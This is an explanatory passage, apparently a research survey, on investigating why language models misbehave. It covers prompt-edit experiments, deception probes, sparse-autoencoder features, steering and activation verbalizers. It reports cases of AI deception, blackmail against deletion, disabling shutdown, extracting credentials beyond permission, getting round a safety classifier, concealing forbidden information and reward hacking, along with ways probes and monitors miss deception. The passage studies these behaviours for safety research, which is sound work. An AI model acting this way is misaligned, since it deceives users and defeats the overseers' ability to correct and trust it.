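DeepSeek R1 learned from a note that somebody had sabotaged its evaluation. After the test, the researchers asked it whether it had seen anything suspicious, and counted "no" as deception. R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs when the saboteur was supposedly an earlier instance of itself, but in only 7.4% when it was a whistleblowing developer. The same change reduced the deception rates of the other models they compared by no more than half.

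R1 might have answered no because it thought the note was outside the scope of the question. To check this, Singh and colleagues changed the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun rather than to hinder weapons development. R1 then concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the note was relevant.

Another possible explanation is that R1 trusted a note from an earlier instance of itself more than one from a developer. Its reasoning expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs when the note came from the earlier instance and 16.6% when it came from the developer. This difference seems too small to explain the gap in deception, although R1 could have trusted one source more without writing any doubts about the other.

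The researchers tentatively conclude that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. The pattern also appeared when the earlier instance had tampered with the test because of surveillance or its own planned replacement, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the weapons story.

Consistency doesn't fully explain R1's behavior, however, because a model that just wanted to match its earlier conduct should also have hidden tampering done for fun. R1 seems to have needed a serious reason as well as a familiar source. The wording of the note mattered too. R1 deceived people much less often when the researchers removed the note's closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this". The rate also fell sharply when they replaced that line with an expression of doubt and told R1 to decide for itself what to report.

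In the version where the earlier instance expressed doubt, it had still tampered with the test for the same reason. If R1 were hiding the tampering to protect itself from punishment, the doubt should have made little difference. R1 may instead have been following the earlier instance's wishes, or treating its confidence as evidence that the tampering was right. Investigators could test which of these two explanations is correct by having the earlier instance express confidence in its decision but ask R1 to report it anyway.

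The result doesn't hold consistently across other models. When the researchers combined several sources with several reasons for the tampering, DeepSeek v3.2 tended to conceal more for the whistleblower than for its earlier self, but its preference depended on the reason. They had little confidence that they could predict its behaviour for untested combinations.

### Whether sensitivity to the prompt clears the model

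Hopman and colleagues examined scenarios in which models blackmailed people who were about to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

This shows that the 86% rate is a poor estimate of how the model behaves without such encouragement. One could also argue that the instruction excuses the model. It directed the model's attention to its own goals in a story that contained a threat and a way to remove it, and the model may have inferred that the user wanted to see what it would do. If a model blackmails someone because it sincerely believes that this is its task, the blackmail isn't misalignment in the sense used here.

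The size of the drop alone can't support the argument, because a motive leads to action only when circumstances call for it. Kimi never disclosed anything when the legal review was routine, but that doesn't show it had no ethical concerns. The prompt in the blackmail scenario did not ask for blackmail, and a model firmly opposed to blackmail could have considered its goals and still refused. Claude also blackmailed someone in nearly one in five runs without the instruction.

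What an edit shows about a model's motive depends on what the edit changed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied models that were instructed both to solve a set of mathematical problems and to let themselves be shut down. The models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the problems, but stopped doing so when the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. This supports confusion as the explanation, because the edit resolved a real conflict between instructions. Removing Hopman and colleagues' instruction resolved no such conflict. That instruction prompted the model to think about goals, which could have brought out a motive the model already had or suggested one to it.

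In its 2026 simulations of newer models, Anthropic draws a related distinction between harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, and agentic misalignment, in which it pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. A case where the model is told to reflect on its goals doesn't fit neatly into either category. An investigator could keep that instruction and add that the user wants the company's staff treated honestly. If the blackmail stopped, that would suggest that the model had misunderstood what the user wanted, though the new sentence might instead have made it think it was more likely to be caught. The investigator would need separate tests to find out whether the model knew better.

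Prompt sensitivity is more useful for estimating risk than for assigning blame. If a model acts dangerously only when the prompt contains one unusual sentence, its developer may be able to keep that sentence out of its own products. But the developer can't control everything that users write, and other sentences may have the same effect. Running the model with many ordinary prompts, including some that encourage independence in different words, would give a better estimate of the risk.

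### Generating experiments automatically

Most published investigations of this kind cover a handful of behaviours because people have to devise the edits and check them. Karvonen and colleagues automated the process with CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which Anthropic published in August 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
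2. Another model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigator agent proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. A separate AI judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, the model Gemma explained a function, randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were renamed a and b. Other names that suggested a range also caused the error, which supports the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the calculation.

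In another investigation, a model had helped an employee secretly get round a safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this behaviour to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". This identifies a cause, but not a motive. The model may have taken the instruction to be bold as permission to ignore the rules, or it may not have recognised that it was breaking any.

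CHIVE produces a written explanation for each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these as ground truth, because a language model writes them and many probably omit an important cause or are partly wrong. The measured results are more reliable. For example, renaming the inputs reduced Gemma's error from 26 answers in 30 to one, whatever the correct explanation is. A cheaper or less able investigator can therefore also produce valid measurements, even if it thinks of less interesting experiments. A full investigation with Opus costs about one or two dollars.

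To test whether anyone can predict these results, the researchers turn each one into a claim that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out those in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator agent thought them worth testing. AI judges also filter out experiments that changed several things at once, results that don't reproduce, and behaviour with no coherent cause, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit.

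The wide gap between the thresholds makes false positives rare, but errors still happen. With 30 answers per condition, an edit that changed the true rate from 65% to 35% would appear to change it by 15 points or less about one time in nine.

The thresholds also favour behaviour with one decisive cause. If the funding-email edits had been CHIVE experiments, the researchers would have discarded the ethical edit because its 30-point effect falls between the thresholds. They would have labelled the claim about the automated workflow false, because removing the sentence about it changed the rate by only 14 points. Success at predicting CHIVE's results therefore doesn't guarantee success with a model that has several overlapping motives.

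In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Tools that read the target model's activations did not improve Opus's predictions. The researchers also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at this, including on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training, and came within 0.03 of Opus on AUROC. AUROC measures how reliably a predictor gives true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

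Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model trained in this way draws on private knowledge of its own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The training seems to have taught them facts about behaviour that any similar model could learn.

Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of experiments, but misled stronger ones because their specific claims were often wrong. An investigator should therefore treat a trained model's confident account of its own behaviour as a hypothesis and run an experiment to test it.

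Changing the suspected cause is easy when it is a phrase in the prompt, and most of the behaviour CHIVE finds is fairly simple. It is much harder when the suspected cause is something the model never wrote down, such as a belief that it was being tested. The investigator can remove signs of a test from the prompt, but can't be sure that this removes the belief.

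## Probing and steering a model's internal activations

An investigator with access to the weights can search the model's activations for a belief that does not appear in its output. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of the network computes a list of thousands of numbers, called the activation vector. These vectors contain much of the information the model has computed about the text so far. It is often easy to find a concept in them, but harder to show that the concept affected what the model did.

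### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. To build one for deception, researchers collect a few thousand passages in which an assistant replies to somebody, and label each reply honest or deceptive. They run the model on every passage and save one activation vector from each, often from a middle layer at the last token. They then fit a logistic formula, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as the baseline in a comparison of deception probes:

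P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The logistic function σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Fitting adjusts w and b until the labelled examples get roughly the right probabilities. The model doesn't change, and running the finished probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

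With thousands of numbers in each vector, a probe can pick up almost any difference between the two sets of passages. If the deceptive replies are shorter than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect short replies. Testing it on passages held back from the same collection won't expose this, because the deceptive replies there will tend to be shorter too. Researchers need to test the probe on a different kind of data. For example, they might train it on lies about trivia and test it on an agent that lies about deleting a file.

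If the probe fails that test, they can train a fresh one on half of the new data and test it on the other half, as *Beyond Liars' Bench* does with each of its test sets. If the fresh probe succeeds, the information was in the activations and the old probe had learned the wrong thing.

A long reply may contain one lie among many true statements, which makes it hard to know where to read the activations. Researchers therefore often add a question after the reply, such as "Was your last response deceptive?", and fill in the answer "No" for the model. They can then read the activations at that "No", which is a lie if the reply was deceptive.

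### Deception probes and where they fail

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. On the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than chance. They reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90% on versions of those models trained to reason.

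Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that carry this information. A linear probe measures how far activations lie along one direction in activation space, which its weights define. The researchers removed that direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. They found about 20 usable directions in one model and nearly 100 in two others. Some may represent things that merely accompany deceptive arguments in that dataset, rather than deception itself. But if models represent deception in many ways, a probe trained on one kind of lie may well miss another.

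In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with more varied data and larger probes. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They looked only for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false, rather than deception in general, which usually involves an intention. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript contains the evidence, such as a tool result that the assistant then contradicts. Most examples add a follow-up question like "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The answer may be honest or dishonest whatever came before it, which should stop the probe from just learning to recognise dishonest conversations. Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

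The researchers tested these probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 98.0% on the BashArena scenarios, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models monitoring the same actions. The language models could not see the agents' reasoning, so the comparison applies to cases where the chain of thought is missing or unreliable. The researchers had assigned the side tasks, so the test covered detecting a hidden activity but not finding a motive for it.

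In another test, which matters more for forensics, they had two model organisms (models deliberately given known flaws or goals) deny the same hidden goal. One denial was true and the other was a lie. Nobody could tell the two transcripts apart by reading them, but a probe separated the activations with an AUROC of 99.5%. With a threshold chosen in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and raised false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. The probe was trained on quite different lies, so it is unlikely to be detecting only the difference between these two models.

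According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, Cooney and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on models with hidden goals and found them ineffective. The new probes work well in the same setting, so the earlier failure does not mean the information was absent. But an investigator can't know in advance whether an untested probe will work.

The follow-up question also affects the result. On BashArena, where runs are long, the researchers got false alarms until they asked specifically about "a hidden side task". Someone investigating a real incident may not know what to ask about. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts include reasoning, and most of them are artificial, so the scores may not hold for a reasoning model in the middle of a long, real job.

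### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good probe will raise mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and a company uses it on 100,000 runs, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 90 of the deceptive runs but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

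In general, if r is the share of runs that are deceptive, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f its false alarm rate:

P(deceptive | alarm) = r × t / [r × t + (1 − r) × f]

Catching every deceptive run would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured a 94% detection rate and a 3% false alarm rate on hidden goals. At those rates, only 3% of alarms would be correct if one denial in 1,000 were a lie. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. The false alarm rate must also apply to whole runs. A probe that scores 100 steps of a run, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each, will wrongly flag 63% of honest runs at least once.

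An alarm is more likely to be right in a forensic investigation, which starts from a run that somebody already had reason to suspect. If one suspicious incident in ten involves deception, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be right, assuming it still wrongly flags only 1% of the honest runs. That rate may be higher among suspicious runs, because an agent that deletes monitoring code by mistake has still been reading about monitoring, which may set off the probe. If the rate is 20%, only a third of the alarms would be right. Investigators should therefore measure the false alarm rate on innocent runs that resemble the incident, such as runs where an engineer asked the agent to delete the monitor.

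### Breaking activations into features

A probe can find only what somebody trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces a large list of possible concepts without any labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector a by adding together a few directions from a very large set:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is at the current token. In the standard version, training minimises:

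‖a − rebuilt a‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the features are inactive at any given token. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The SAE that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.5 had about 3 million features.

The features come without names, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. The label may be too narrow. In Opus 4.5, Anthropic tracked a feature labeled as fraud or deception, which activated on descriptions of scams and false identities. It also activated when somebody asked the model to play a human character, even in harmless exercises with instructions such as "craft empathetic, professional emails". Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the role-play as deceptive.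 But the feature may represent pretending in general, in which case an investigator who took the label literally could mistake harmless role-play for fraud.

A feature can also activate because the model is reading about a concept. Anthropic had to deal with this when it scanned training transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for features related to deception, reward hacking and similar concerns. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and researchers discarded groups where the model had only been reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.

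Some of the remaining cases were still ambiguous. In one, a user asked for a code change that involved deleting files. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing activated as the model considered emptying them. This was a valid solution, so the feature's activation doesn't show that the user would have objected.

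The absence of an active feature is also weak evidence that the model isn't representing a concept. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file after being told not to modify the tests. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to put activations into words, repeatedly mentioned grading when describing Mythos Preview's activations. Anthropic found no active feature for graders, and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

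### Choosing features by attribution

Many features are active in a long transcript, and most have nothing to do with the bad action. To narrow them down, OpenAI researchers have compared a misbehaving model with a normal one and picked the features whose activation differed most. This requires a suitable second model, and the features that differ most may not cause the behaviour.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, need only the misbehaving model to choose the features. They give it the same prompt repeatedly until they have one bad completion and one acceptable one. For each completion they estimate how much every feature contributed to it:

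attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The first bracket measures how sensitive the completion is to the feature's direction d. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in the activations would change the probability the model assigns to the completion. The second bracket measures how much more active d is than usual, since ā is the model's average activation vector over many prompts. A feature scores highly only if it was unusually active and its activity made the completion more likely. The researchers average the score over the prompt's tokens.

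Suppose that, for one token, a feature is 3 units more active than usual and each unit lowers the surprise by 0.2 nats. Its attribution is 0.6 nats, so returning it to its usual level would make the bad completion about 45% less likely. If its attribution for the acceptable completion is 0.1 nats, the difference of 0.5 nats suggests that the feature favoured the bad one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing could measure each feature's effect exactly by resetting the features one at a time and rerunning the model, but they typically use an SAE with 2 million features. The formula estimates all the effects from one gradient. It assumes that each effect is proportional to the size of the change. If a completion is already so likely that small changes make no difference, the gradient will be close to zero, and the formula will miss a feature whose complete removal would have mattered.

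They applied the method to two models. One had become broadly harmful after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first and 148 for the second. For each model, they took the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution and tested them by adding or removing them during new runs. More of these features changed the behaviour than did the 100 features chosen by activation difference, and the average change was larger. They used the effects of random features as the comparison.

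The same feature ranked highest in both cases. Amplifying it increased harmful behaviour by 53% and wrongful endorsement by 40%. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because it is most active on heated political argument and makes the model's output aggressive. Few investigators would have guessed that it was related to agreeing with users too readily. But the feature is a poor explanation of why a model endorsed a false belief, because it doesn't show whether the model recognised the belief as false.

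### From reading a concept to showing that it mattered

Investigators can make three claims about a concept in a model's activations, and each needs more evidence than the one before. The table illustrates them with an agent that deletes a monitoring script.

| Claim | Evidence needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the activations | A probe or feature that works on new data | The activations distinguish monitoring scripts from other scripts, as they would in most models that had read the file |
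| The model uses the concept | Changing its strength changes behaviour across many tasks | With the concept weakened, the agent no longer treats monitoring scripts differently |
| The concept drove this action | Changing its strength just before the action changes how often the action follows | With the concept weakened, the agent deletes the script in 10% of continuations instead of 60% |

Even the result in the last row doesn't establish the agent's motive. The agent would have to recognise the script as a monitor whether it wanted to avoid being watched or thought the user wanted monitoring turned off.

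There are two main ways to change a concept's strength. Ablation resets the activations to their usual level along one direction, and steering pushes them along it by a chosen amount:

ablation: new a = a − ((a − ā) · d) d

steering: new a = a + α d

Here d has length 1. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one inhibits it. The investigator makes the change while resampling the run from a point before the action.

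Strong steering in any direction can produce activations that never occur in normal use, which may make the model's output careless or incoherent. So the investigator should repeat the experiment with equally strong steering in random directions. If the tested direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions only one time in 20.

Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 show why steering experiments need random controls. Researchers inhibited several directions associated with being tested, about as strongly as they could without making the output strange. In automated audits, the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Inhibiting random features also increased misbehaviour, though by less, so the increase alone doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had been behaving well because it knew it was in a test. In tests of sycophancy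 and of whether the model would help deceive a user, the random features sometimes had as much effect as the test-related directions. The blackmail scenario gave clearer evidence, because blackmail rose slightly when researchers inhibited some of the test-related directions but not when they inhibited random ones.

A random direction may be too easy a control to beat, since the model may hardly use it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead built control directions from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Inhibiting evaluation awareness still led to more misbehaviour than the controls did. Most of the increase was in cooperation with users' harmful requests, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

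Negative results also need careful interpretation. If a model represents deception along dozens of directions, as Boxo and colleagues found, removing one may not change its behavior.

### The search results that Claude Opus 4.5 left out

Anthropic used features to investigate an apparent lie by an early version of Opus 4.5. It occurred in an automated audit, in which another model played the user and supplied the results of Claude's tool calls. The user asked Claude what it would most like to look up. Claude searched for news about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and the auditor returned invented reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. Claude had been told in its instructions that the user would not see the search results. It left out the scandal and told the user that the field was making good progress, as if it had found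 that in the results.

Claude's maker, Anthropic, concluded that Claude probably left out bad news about the company because Anthropic had trained it to ignore suspicious tool results, even though the omission looks like an attempt to hide the news. A feature for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions or false information planted in a model's input, activated on the search results. Another, for ignoring prompt injections, activated before Claude began its reply.

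The researchers then looked for the same features in a random sample of training transcripts and found the pattern again. In one transcript, Claude silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters, which loyalty to Anthropic can't explain.

Two other features make the omission look less innocent. One, for holding back one's true thoughts, was active before the reply, and the other, for fake explanations, was active during it. Anthropic took this to mean that the model internally represented the omission as concealment or deception. The role-play result from the same model is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation, because the fraud feature was active in the role-play even though nobody was deceiving anyone.

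As a further check, Anthropic had the model continue the transcript in other voices, for example as the author of a document analysing the conversation. In these analyses, the model often identified the search results as fake, and in 12 of 30 it acknowledged that Claude's reply could be seen as uncooperative or deceptive. This is weaker evidence than the features, because a model reading the transcript afterwards could notice things it had not considered while writing the reply.

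The transcript contains no reasoning between the search results and the reply, so support for the prompt-injection explanation came from the features, not the text. The features also raised the possibility that Claude knew it was misleading the user. But Anthropic did not report a steering test of this case, so the evidence shows only that these concepts were present. An investigator could restart the run after the search, inhibit the prompt-injection features and see whether Claude then reported the scandal. Replacing the reports with equally suspicious ones about another company would also help.

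*If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes this among its cases with benign explanations. The benign explanation seems right for why Claude ignored the reports, but it is less convincing for the false summary, because a model that distrusts its search results can tell the user so.

### Why Claude Mythos Preview overreached

Anthropic combined features with steering in several of its investigations of Mythos Preview. The episodes it investigated came from early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes such behaviour is much rarer and milder in the final version.

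In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when this search began and grew stronger during the memory scan. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model proposed tools for reading the memory directly. Features for persisting after failure and trying a fallback were also active. Anthropic speculates that the drive to do what the user wanted outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The company found signs that the model knew the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but no clear evidence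 that it knew they were explicitly wrong.

The researchers then steered the model on this transcript. Inhibiting the feature for unsafe code reduced the model's search for credentials, as one would expect if the feature had helped cause the search. The model never considered searching and tried ordinary methods instead. But strongly amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other episodes, moderate amplification made misconduct more common and stronger amplification made it rarer.

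Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it, so a small increase in the feature makes the model consider the action and a large increase makes it refuse. This fits the finding that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, including "hateful" and "disgusted", although the similarity was slight (0.13, where 1 means identical).

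An investigator who tried only strong amplification, and saw that it stopped the search, might have wrongly concluded that recognising the danger always held the model back. Investigators should therefore steer in both directions and at several strengths, and read the new transcripts as well as count outcomes. In this case, the explicit refusals make it unlikely that steering had merely confused the model.

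A second investigation concerned destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers resampled real transcripts from just before the action while amplifying or inhibiting various directions. They derived some directions from stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, and others from runs in which the model played a particular personality.

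Amplifying the "peaceful" or "relaxed" directions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Amplifying frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did amplifying traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In runs without steering, positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. This agreement makes it more likely that these directions affect the model's behavior in ordinary use and not only during steering.

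This explanation would have been hard to get from the text. It suggests that the model often did damage because it acted without deliberating, which is some evidence that it didn't intend harm. If so, making the model deliberate before it runs irreversible commands should help prevent the damage.

In another episode, the evidence from the internals was less conclusive. A safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model wrote that the block was right, then planned a script that would let the user add the flag at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them. But the activation verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. To reconcile these findings, Anthropic suggests that the features reflected the model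 getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. If so, these features would look much the same whether the model was mistaken or misaligned.

In a rarer kind of episode, the model also covered up what it had done. Its instructions prohibited it from reading database records that contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model used the answer without saying so, and gave a margin of error wide enough to avoid suspicion, reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

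That remark is incriminating even without any measurement of activations. The features mainly helped show when the misconduct began. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the broad search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model saw the answer by accident and then chose to conceal it, although nothing could also have shown up earlier because the SAE lacked a relevant feature.

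Features were less useful for finding where these tendencies came from. Anthropic compared the model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. After that training, cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, whose effects often changed during training. In some cases, they had more success searching the text of the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. They found examples in which very similar behaviour had been rewarded.

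### Later investigations at Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The permissions case raises the question of whether this awareness means the model recognised a rule or recognised that the user would object.

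*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes Anthropic's interpretability team shifting towards forensic investigation and finding root causes. The team has contributed to investigations of cyberattacks by Claude on real systems, and of an incident during cyber testing by AISI. One reason Lindsey gives for the shift is that written reasoning is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so investigators have less text to check a feature's label against.

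## Translating activations into words

An activation verbalizer writes an open-ended description of an activation vector in ordinary English. Unlike a probe, which detects only what researchers trained it to detect, a verbalizer can help an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for. However, it is hard to know how much of the description to believe.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

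Nobody knows what a correct description of an activation would be, so researchers can't train a verbalizer on a set of right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by having a second model rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and Anthropic published the method in May 2026. It works as follows:

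1. The researchers run the target model, the one they want to understand, on a large collection of text and save activation vectors from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They make two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of one token in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the snippets and produces a vector.
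3. Plain copies write nonsense, so the researchers first train both on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
4. The two then train together without summaries. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style.

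The error is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean vector)

A reconstruction that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The summaries alone usually scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8. So the descriptions leave out 20% to 40% of the variation, and the missing part may include what an investigator needs.

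The reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code that looks like English. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

### What the method found in audits

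Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

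The model seemed to persistently represent the user's real first language as something other than English. Probably no one would have thought to build a probe for this in advance. The pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. These examples fit the hypothesis closely, but only retraining the model without them would show that they caused the problem.

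In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had instructions to report results accurately, yet it gave 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this.

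The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing is reasonable evidence against a plan, though the NLA reads only one layer and could have missed a plan represented in another.

Another test of NLAs used a model organism, a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI auditor had to trace the model's behavior to this root cause.

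Auditors without access to the training data sometimes succeeded just by talking to the model and using an NLA. Auditors had not reliably managed this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which linked the chocolate to the model's other odd behaviors.

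The benefit of NLAs was limited. They did not significantly increase the number of individual oddities that the auditors found. They gave no benefit when the auditors could search just the early training documents, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost at once. The layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer near the middle of the network produced references to reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

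### Evaluation awareness that the model never states

A model may recognise a test without saying so. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. But the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measurement changed when the belief should change. For each transcript, they had the NLA describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses. They flagged the transcript if another model judged that at least one description showed awareness of a test. The judge agreed with the researchers' grading on 97% of 186 descriptions.

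They made three comparisons:

- Tests against real use: the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested.
- Steering: on six evaluations, pushing the model's activations towards the idea of being tested raised the measured awareness, and pushing them away lowered it.
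- Realism: Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use, even when the model's text gives no sign of it, but weaker evidence that it detects a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the researchers derived the direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. But adding the idea of a test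 to the activations could make a verbalizer mention tests even if the model didn't believe it was being tested.

To check whether the NLA detects the model's belief that it is being tested or only the prompt's format, an investigator could give the model a real request written like an exam question, and a test written like a real request but with a file that clearly hints it is a test. If the NLA detects belief, its descriptions should depend on the hint rather than the format.

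The percentages also don't measure how confident the model was. If an NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description per thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would contain at least one such error (1 − 0.999^50). With 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts flagged, the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%, so a 6% rate on an evaluation does not clearly stand out.

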